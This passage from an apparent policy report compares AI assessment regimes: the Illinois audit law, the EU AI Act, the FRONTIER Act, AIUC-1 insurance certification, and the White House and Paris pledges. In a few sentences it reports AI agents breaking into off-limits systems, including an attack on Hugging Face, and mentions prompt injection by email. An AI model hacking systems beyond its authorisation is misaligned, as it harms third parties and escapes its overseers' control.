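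The network does not issue certificates, and its members do not have to accept each other's conclusions. Its work is closest to the first step of recognition. The second step would require the institutes to let foreign colleagues inspect how they work, including their mistakes.

### The search for the laxest certifier

If every country accepts every other country's certificates, a developer can get certified wherever the checks are weakest. Faveri and colleagues call this "regulatory venue shopping" and think consistent rules would discourage it. Identical requirements would remove one reason to shop around, but a developer could still look for a country whose assessors apply them much less rigorously.

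The risk of having a lax accreditation body grows with the number of members. If each of ten bodies independently had a 5% chance of being lax, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one was (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A single lax body could affect all ten countries, because its certifiers could serve developers from any of them. A certificate from one assessor allowed PIP to sell throughout the European market.

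Accreditation bodies usually guard against laxity through peer review. Reviewers can recommend that the other members suspend a lax body, which would cause problems for every certifier that relies on it. But reviewers have a reason to soften their criticism, because the body they review may one day review theirs. EU law adds a stronger protection by forbidding national accreditation bodies to compete with each other and normally requiring certifiers to seek accreditation in their own country.

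Neither measure stops a developer from choosing a lenient certifier. A better remedy would be for countries to re-test a random sample of systems with foreign certificates and publish how often the results differ. They could then recognise certificates only from countries whose results the re-tests confirmed. The cost would be modest for automated tests, and countries could share it.

### Limits from national security

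The other main objection is that governments will not share what they know about the most dangerous capabilities. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may be useful to someone who wants to build one. Classified tests make recognition even harder because foreign governments cannot see the questions. The United States also has some control over who may test the strongest American models, as the European Commission found when it sought access to Mythos.

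Supporters of recognition can reply that most findings are not secret. Japan can tell Singapore how a company manages AI risks, or how often a hiring tool makes mistakes, without revealing anything about weapons. Close allies can also share sensitive results selectively, for example by letting a foreign expert watch a test in a secure room. The expert would learn more than a one-line assurance could convey, but would not receive a copy of the test questions.

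Rival countries are harder to deal with, but there is one encouraging precedent in auditing. For more than a decade, China prevented the American accounting board from fully inspecting audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly on grounds of state secrecy. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if this continued. The board announced in 2022 that it had gained complete access for the first time.

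China gave way because its companies stood to lose a lot of money. A large market could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to admit models that its assessors cannot check. This would work less well on a government that regarded the model as a military asset, and a country that depended on the model might not dare to refuse it.

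## Laws that require outside assessment

Most outside assessment of frontier AI is voluntary for the developer, but Illinois and the European Union have made some assessment compulsory. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. The EU requires outside approval for a few kinds of AI system and lets the makers of most others assess their own systems. For frontier models, it relies on a voluntary code to bring in outside evaluators.

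### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act was the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. They may have expected the audits to be useful or easy to pass.

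The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. The audit requirement applies only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue would not be covered.

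The law addresses catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. The definition would not cover a chatbot that harmed thousands of people in separate incidents.

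Each large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", its own written rules for managing these risks. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects its unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using models internally.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law that contains this duty. The same section requires the developer to:

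- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release, with summaries of its risk assessments;
- send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

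Lawyers disagree about what the audit covers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it covers the developer's obligations under the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) limits it to the section on frameworks, which matches the wording of the law. On this narrower reading, nobody has to audit whether the company reported safety incidents within the required 72 hours or protected its whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections.

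Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes. The law does not mention access to the company's systems, or even the few interviews that an AAL-1 audit includes.

Under the Illinois law, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence and have experience employing or contracting frontier safety experts. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. The law sets no cooling-off period and no limit on how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, and the state does not approve auditors in advance.

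The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. It must also describe the methods used and name the staff involved, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself, to protect such things as trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. Without seeing it, officials can hardly judge whether the redactions are justified.

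Only the state's attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It is also about Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for the price of an AAL-2 audit, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay no more in fines than it saved. Bad publicity would probably do the company more harm than the fine.

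The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must start filing yearly statements identifying themselves and their owners. After a hearing, the emergency management agency can fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement or to correct false information in it. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. A company that crosses the revenue threshold after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor. The law sets no date by which the auditor must finish, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or even 2029.

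### Does the Illinois auditor judge safety?

The auditor judges compliance. The law sets no maximum level of risk, and the developer chooses its own thresholds.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to add safeguards once a model triples a novice's chance of making a virus. Tests suggest that a new model doubles that chance, and the company releases the model without them. The auditor checks whether the company ran the promised tests, compared the result with the threshold and had the right managers review the decision. If it did all this, the company has complied, even if the auditor thinks that doubling the chance is far too dangerous.

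The penalties also discourage strict promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its own framework and precise commitments carry much more legal risk than vague ones. A developer can loosen any rule in its framework that it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

The audit is still useful because it could reveal that a company skipped a test or overruled its safety staff. California and New York require similar frameworks but, according to the law firm Akerman, have no clear way to check whether developers follow them. The ban on misleading statements also gives auditors a reason to examine the model itself. If the company has written that its model cannot help with a biological weapon, an auditor can reasonably ask for the evidence.

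This modest approach may explain why the bill passed so easily. *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares state and international rules, finds that the most demanding state proposals have failed, while those that match existing industry practice have become law.

### Which AI systems need outside approval in the EU?

Most high-risk AI systems do not need outside certification under the EU's AI Act of 2024. A system can count as high-risk in two ways, and the way it qualifies largely determines who assesses it.

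The first way AI can be classed as high-risk is through product law. AI is high-risk if it is, or is part of, a product such as a medical device or a lift that existing law already requires an outside assessor to check. The same assessor checks the AI against the AI Act's requirements during the usual product assessment. If product law lets makers certify the product themselves, the AI is not high-risk by this route.

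The second way is through a list of sensitive uses, including recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, critical infrastructure, policing and border control. For every category on the list except biometrics, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) does the conformity assessment itself.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | The provider |
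| Software that scores people's creditworthiness | The provider |
| Facial recognition that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Facial recognition that does not, or for which no such standards exist | A notified body |
| Diagnostic AI in a medical device that needs a notified body | The medical device's notified body |

If police or immigration authorities will use the biometric system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body. The biometrics category also includes emotion recognition, but not systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as those that unlock phones.

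A provider can avoid the assessment if it concludes that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system does only a narrow clerical task. The provider must document its reasons, and authorities can challenge them. Systems that profile people do not qualify for this exception.

A notified body's assessment of a biometric system is more thorough than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. The notified body examines both the provider's quality management and the system's technical documents. It can inspect the training and test data, run its own tests and, if all other evidence is insufficient, ask for the trained model and its parameters. The certificate lasts at most four years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. But the provider chooses and pays the notified body, as the manufacturer PIP did for its breast implants.

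### Standards, the CE mark and the new dates

The AI Act states its requirements broadly. For instance, a high-risk system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to turn these broad requirements into specific ones. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 42001 does not have this status, and European experts have been writing a separate standard for quality management.

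When the assessment is complete, the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which software can carry in digital form. On a recruitment tool, the mark is the provider's own statement that it has met the rules, though buyers can easily read more into it. If a notified body took part, its four-digit number appears next to the mark, so buyers can tell whether an outsider checked the system by looking for that number.

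The standards have come late. The Commission originally wanted them by April 2025, but they were unfinished in November 2025, when it proposed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
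| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many countries were also slow to set up the arrangements for appointing notified bodies, which added to the delay. The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that appointing them could take a long time. Its stricter law on devices came into force in May 2017, but no notified body had approval to work under it until January 2019, and the shortage contributed to later extensions of the deadlines. A shortage should be less of a problem for AI in general, because so few of the listed uses need a notified body. The risk is greater for makers of medical AI, because their assessors must learn about machine learning on top of their existing work.

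### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The provider must evaluate such a model, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The model does not need a CE mark or an assessment by a notified body, and the Act does not expressly require an outside evaluator.

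The requirement for outside evaluators comes from a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Developers may sign it and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. There are two exceptions. A company need not bring in outsiders for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. It can also proceed without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

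The first exception saves evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. To use it, the company needs evidence that the new model is no more dangerous, such as test scores that are no higher, so a more capable successor should not qualify. The second exception is easier to abuse, because a developer could offer poor terms, attract no applicants and report that it had tried. But the field has only a few hundred people, so some genuine searches will fail too, and a code without this exception could block a release for lack of evaluators.

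Signatories to the code also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable versions of their models, including versions with few safeguards. They promise not to sue evaluators who test in good faith and follow the rules. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this access.

A company that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model.

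### One model under both laws

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and releases it in Chicago and Paris in March 2028. The company has signed the European code. The model exceeds both computing thresholds, and the company exceeds the Illinois revenue threshold.

| | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Outside check before release | None required | Evaluation for systemic risks, unless an exception applies |
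| Outside check afterwards | Audit every year | Continued access for evaluators; the Commission may run tests |
| What the outsiders examine | Whether the company met its legal duties and followed its framework | What the model can do and how it behaves |
| What the public sees | Summary and redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to manage the risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue, here $60 million |

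In Illinois, an auditor hired in January might finish before the March release, and the next audit might not start until 2029. The model could therefore be on sale for most of a year before an auditor examined how the company had handled it. The European evaluators should examine the model before its release, but they would not examine much of the company itself, and the code does not require anyone to publish their full report. Each law fills some of the other's gaps, so a company subject to both faces more useful scrutiny than it would under either one.

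In Europe, customers who build products on the model have their own duties. A firm that turns it into recruitment software must carry out its own conformity assessment. If a manufacturer builds it into a diagnostic device that requires outside assessment, a notified body must approve the device. Neither assessment would cover the model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

A smaller company, with revenue of $400 million, would not need an audit in Illinois but would still have to publish a basic report on the model. The European duties would apply in full because they do not depend on revenue.

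### Attempts to override state law

The Trump administration wants a single federal policy in place of state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump tried again in December with an executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". WLF (2026), the blog of the Washington Legal Foundation, argued in June that overriding state laws would still take a bipartisan compromise. An executive order cannot repeal state laws. The administration can challenge them in court or put financial pressure on states, but a general override needs an act of Congress.

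Two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, have tried to write one. Their first draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on the development of AI for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes three tiers of developer:

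| Tier | Threshold | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Yearly audit of compliance with its own framework |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent in three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

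The bill would fix several weaknesses in the Illinois law. It would count spending, so it would cover a well-funded start-up with modest sales. A federal official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, so a company could not rely on empty promises. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would give auditors access to staff and systems as well as documents. Fines could reach $1 million per violation for each day it continued, so a company that broke one rule for 30 days could owe $30 million.

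Only the top tier would get a safety judgement, made by its licensed verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary, unlike officials in Illinois, would then have the power to suspend the model's development or use, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one.

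In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's office lists the Illinois law among the clause's targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI audits, praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", according to Capitol Releases, which collects congressional press statements.

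The bill, H.R. 9925, went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November and will control the next Congress. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects state laws to keep differing but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Such a standard would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

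Illinois has prepared for a federal law. Its agency can designate federal rules as equivalent, and a developer that follows them then counts, to that extent, as complying with the state law. The federal rules must include independent audits about as strict as the state's or stricter, so the voluntary testing process that Trump set up in June 2026 would not qualify.

### Have the laws come too early?

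Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". That phrase has a settled meaning in financial auditing, but nobody has agreed on what a good audit of a frontier developer involves. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure. Suitable auditors are also scarce. Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

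Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and the large international accounting firms can already do the work. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified what qualifications auditors need. Didech is probably right about the narrow audit that Illinois requires, because auditors can check whether a company kept its written promises without an agreed pass mark for dangerous capabilities. The objection is stronger against the federal bill, whose verifiers would have to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

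The drawback of Europe's decision to wait for standards is that providers of recruitment and credit software do not have to meet the high-risk rules for 16 months. Its rule for biometrics deals with missing standards more sensibly, since a provider with no standard to follow must go to a notified body. Illinois could help standards develop because it requires auditors to describe their methods. If the redactions leave those descriptions in, other auditors can copy the good methods.

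### Costs and box-ticking

Compulsory assessment can favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, an AAL-1 audit would cost about 0.1% of annual revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold, but between 6% and 12% for a company with revenue of $5 million. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting smaller developers, although one of them could still build a dangerous model. In Europe, self-assessment keeps fees down for most small providers, and the AI Act requires notified bodies to consider a provider's size when setting fees. The wait for an auditor may be a more serious disadvantage than the cost. If the largest developers book the best auditors years ahead, a company that has just crossed a threshold may struggle to find one within 90 days.

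The other common complaint is that legal duties turn into box-ticking. Illinois law creates some pressure toward this. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators or evidence in a lawsuit, and suggests that companies consider how legal privilege applies to the audit process. A developer worried about these risks will prefer a short report with few findings, and it can choose an auditor likely to write one.

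The law makes it harder to treat an audit as a formality. The auditor must assess whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, which a checklist cannot establish, and a named person must sign the result. But nobody is required to re-check the work, and New York City's hiring law had little effect because it was weakly enforced. From 2029, the Illinois agency must report every year on frontier safety and may recommend changes to the law. It could start by asking for access to the unredacted audits and money to have a second auditor repeat a few of them.

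## Incentives and voluntary commitments

Where no law requires an outside assessment, a developer will usually pay for one only if it gains something in return. Governments, insurers and customers can offer a reward, and a few companies have publicly promised assessments without being offered a reward.

| Instrument | Who offers the reward | What a good finding changes |
|---|---|---|
| Public procurement | A government buyer | The seller may bid, or its bid scores higher |
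| Insurance | An insurer | The premium falls or the cover widens |
| Safe harbour | Lawmakers | The developer owes less if somebody sues |
| Safety label | Ordinary buyers | The product sells better |
| Public pledge | Politicians, the press and the public | The company looks responsible, and pressure for a law may ease |

Each instrument depends on the premise that somebody acts on the certificate, but procurement rules and insurance contracts can write that action in beforehand.

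### Public procurement

A government can refuse to buy from uncertified suppliers, or it can just prefer certified ones, as South Korea's AI Basic Act does. Cybersecurity has older examples of the stricter rule. Since 2014, the British government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for certain contracts that involve personal or sensitive data. American federal agencies generally require cloud services to be authorised under a programme called FedRAMP, for which the seller usually hires an accredited assessor.

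Suppose a certificate costs $50,000 and a contract brings the winner a profit of $100,000. If only one buyer asks for the certificate, it pays for itself only if it raises the supplier's chance of winning by at least 50 percentage points. If ten such buyers accept the same certificate, an increase of five points on each bid is enough. Government departments can therefore create more demand for certification by agreeing on one standard than by each writing a strict one.

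Strict rules can also keep good suppliers out. FedRAMP authorisation often took more than a year, a delay that a large company can withstand more easily than a start-up. There are so few AI assessors that suddenly requiring assessment for every public contract would probably cause similar delays.

Governments have a better reason than most customers to ask whether an AI system could harm third parties, because those third parties include their own citizens. They do not always use their buying power to reduce such harm, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military use showed. A developer that expects similar treatment may conclude that its largest public customer does not want more caution.

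### Insurance and AIUC-1

Insurers reward safety because they pay when something goes wrong. Suppose a failure by an AI agent costs a company $1 million, and the yearly chance of one is 1% at careful companies and 5% at careless ones. An insurer that has equal numbers of each and cannot tell them apart must charge every company about $30,000 a year plus its own costs. If an audit tells them apart, the insurer can charge careful companies $10,000 and careless ones $50,000, plus those costs. A careful company then saves $20,000 a year, and a careless one would save $40,000 by becoming careful. For this to work, the audit has to cost less than the company saves, and the insurer has to trust it.

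The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, built its business on linking insurance to safety assessment. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An assessor checks an agent against the standard, and an insurer can use the results to decide what to cover and at what price. Some ordinary business policies exclude harm caused by AI, which gives companies a reason to look for separate cover.

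In October 2026, AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines AIUC-1 with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over areas such as security and confidentiality. Software companies already show SOC 2 reports to corporate customers, so the pairing adds a new test to a document that purchasing departments know to request.

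A SOC 2 examination might establish that only authorised staff can change an agent's instructions, but not how the agent responds to a malicious email containing instructions to ignore them. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of the agent, which Desai notes are repeated by assessors every quarter. Quarterly tests suit products that change every few weeks better than the yearly surveillance audits for ISO/IEC 42001 do.

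Accounting firms and their clients have been quick to advertise their AIUC-1 credentials. Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm in California, announced in November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Two weeks later BlackLine, which sells finance software, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). Being first in such a narrow category is weak evidence that its product is unusually safe, but the announcement suggests that BlackLine expects customers to care about certification.

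AIUC has mixed incentives. It gains from a strict test if it pays part of the claims, but it also gains when more companies pass and buy insurance. SOC 2 has problems too. RISCPoint warned in a press release, *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), that the market for SOC 2 reports was repeating the mistakes that destroyed Enron's auditor. RISCPoint works in that market and may want to discredit cheaper rivals, though the allegations against Delve are consistent with its warning.

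Insurers can correct lax audits if claims arrive often enough. If companies approved by one assessor keep making claims, the insurer can raise their premiums or stop accepting that assessor's reports. Nobody did this for visitors to websites with the TRUSTe seal. Insurers can do it for AI agents that issue wrong refunds or leak customer records, but an engineered epidemic would not give them a series of small claims to learn from.

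### A safe harbour for audited companies

A safe harbour gives a company legal protection if it meets stated conditions. Since 2018, Ohio has let companies sued over data breaches defend themselves by showing that their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. An AI version could protect a developer that had passed an approved audit. California's SB 813 only lets courts treat an audit as relevant evidence.

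Developers have growing reasons to want legal protection. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's IPO prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". OpenAI faces a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million of damage, and courts would make the developer pay for all of it. The yearly chance of an accident is 5%, or 1% if the developer spends $2 million on safety. An audit costs $300,000, the bottom of the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for AAL-1. Developers pass a strict audit only if they spend the $2 million, but all of them pass a lax one.

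| Rule | Careful developer's expected yearly cost | Careless developer's expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $3.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Full protection after a strict audit | $2.3 million | $5.0 million, without an audit |
| Full protection after a lax audit | $2.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Damages cut by 40% after a lax audit | $2.9 million | $3.3 million |

With a strict audit, the developer stays careful and saves $700,000 a year, but nobody compensates the victims of accidents that still happen. With a lax audit, the developer saves another $2 million by dropping its safety work. The expected damage rises from $1 million a year to $5 million, and other people bear all of it.

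An audit can keep developers careful without being perfect. If a careless developer has a 60% chance of passing, its costs are the same whether or not it is careful, so the audit needs to catch more than 40% of careless developers. If passing gives only partial protection, reducing damages by 40%, the developer has a reason to buy the audit and stay careful even if the auditor would pass anyone.

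A safe harbour also adds little where lawsuits are unlikely to succeed. If victims could win only 30% of the time, carelessness would cost the developer $1.5 million a year, less than the price of care and an audit, so the developer would ignore the offer. Lawmakers who want to encourage audits this way first need to make liability a credible threat to developers.

### Safety labels

A label turns an assessor's report into something a shopper can read in a few seconds. Singapore's labels for internet-connected devices, introduced in 2020, have four levels, shown as one to four stars. The first two levels require only the maker's own declaration, so a second star means that the maker claims more, while the upper two require tests by an approved laboratory. A label for chatbots would need to show more clearly than a row of stars whether the product was independently tested.

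The reward comes from buyers, who may pay more for products with a higher level or avoid those without a label. The experiment by Erlei and colleagues suggests that simple labels help people choose better AI systems, even when incomplete. But a chatbot's developer can change the model behind the label overnight, whereas a device can keep the same software for months.

Developers with bad products will not apply for a voluntary label, so shoppers have to notice that it is missing. Independent raters can warn people about these products because they do not wait for developers to apply, but they can examine only what any customer can see. One such rater is Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises parents and rates the risks of AI products for children. In 2025 it rated Google's Gemini for children and teenagers as high risk.

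### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, the AI business of SpaceX. Several of the companies had recently admitted that their models had broken into systems that were off limits to them.

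The text, quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
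2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside assessors.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

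The internal team would be of little use without the outside assessor and the board committee. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began to attack outside systems. An internal team can find a problem and still fail to persuade executives to act on it, so it matters that someone else reports to the board.

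The accord originally had no deadlines. The government's task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, began work in October. It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed the first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

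| Date | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| By the end of December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor and publish a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| By the end of January 2027 | Adopt basic standards for those controls and try to convene the independent board committee |

The wording about the board is the least firm. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies only "will aim to" hold that meeting by the end of January.

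The order of the dates is also odd, because each company is to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may hold its first review before the auditor has found anything. Hiring the auditors first would make sense if they helped design the standards, but they would then be assessing their own advice.

The accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, which Desai calls a critical gap. To keep the promise to hire an auditor, one company could invite a specialist team to work in its offices for months, as OpenAI has with METR and three other groups, while another could pay a consultancy to read its policies for a week. Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will also compete for the few hundred people who specialise in this work, so some may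 have to settle for less experienced auditors.

No date binds the auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December and still have no report a year later.

The accord also does not settle what happens after a bad finding. The report goes to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem. None of the four commitments requires the company to publish the finding, tell the government or delay a release. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) also notes that the accord is unclear about what happens to a company that does not comply. The auditor checks only whether controls operate as the company intended, and controls that do so can still be too weak. The audits in Illinois have the same limit.

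The accord still goes further than the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order, which concerned government tests of AI models' hacking ability before release. The accord covers controls during training and internal problems that such tests would miss. Its deadlines are also easy to check, because from 1 January journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

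### The Paris Call

Six weeks after the accord, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Developers who signed it promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, and keep the means to shut their models down. Signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. These results could be more useful to other assessors than anything in the White House accord, under which companies keep their findings internal.

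In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), developers promise to support outside evaluation only where it is proportionate to the risk and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already allows a little testing could reasonably claim that it has nothing to change. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and adds that it sets no shared limits on risk.

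The list of signers has changed since 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies, and was left open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version of 10 November adds Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone but leaves out one company, Japan's Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the list of urgent priorities.

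The United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Google and Meta are also missing. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies to have joined both the accord and the Paris Call, so no single pledge covers all the leading American developers, and neither covers a Chinese developer. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, questions how effective the declaration can be without the two countries that lead in AI.

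### How companies kept earlier pledges

Five of the six companies in the accord had made a similar promise before. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three other companies promised the Biden White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test their models. Nvidia joined that September. The pledge did not specify how much testing was enough, so almost any outside test would satisfy it.

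*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on the promise to protect model weights from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders have little reason to be confident in a pledge they cannot check.

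At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers also agreed to let governments test new models before release. Politico reported the following April that most had not yet given Britain's institute pre-release access. Access improved with the joint American and British tests later that year. But in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving the British institute access, and 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its promise. Companies have kept the promise unevenly and often late, and those that fell short faced no penalty beyond criticism.

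The chemical industry's record is also discouraging. American manufacturers adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands of people. For its first decade or so, the programme had no outside audits and no real sanctions. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. They suspected that poor performers had joined to benefit from the programme's reputation. The industry later required members to get outside certification, and the White House accord has at least begun with that step.

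### Do voluntary steps lead to law or delay it?

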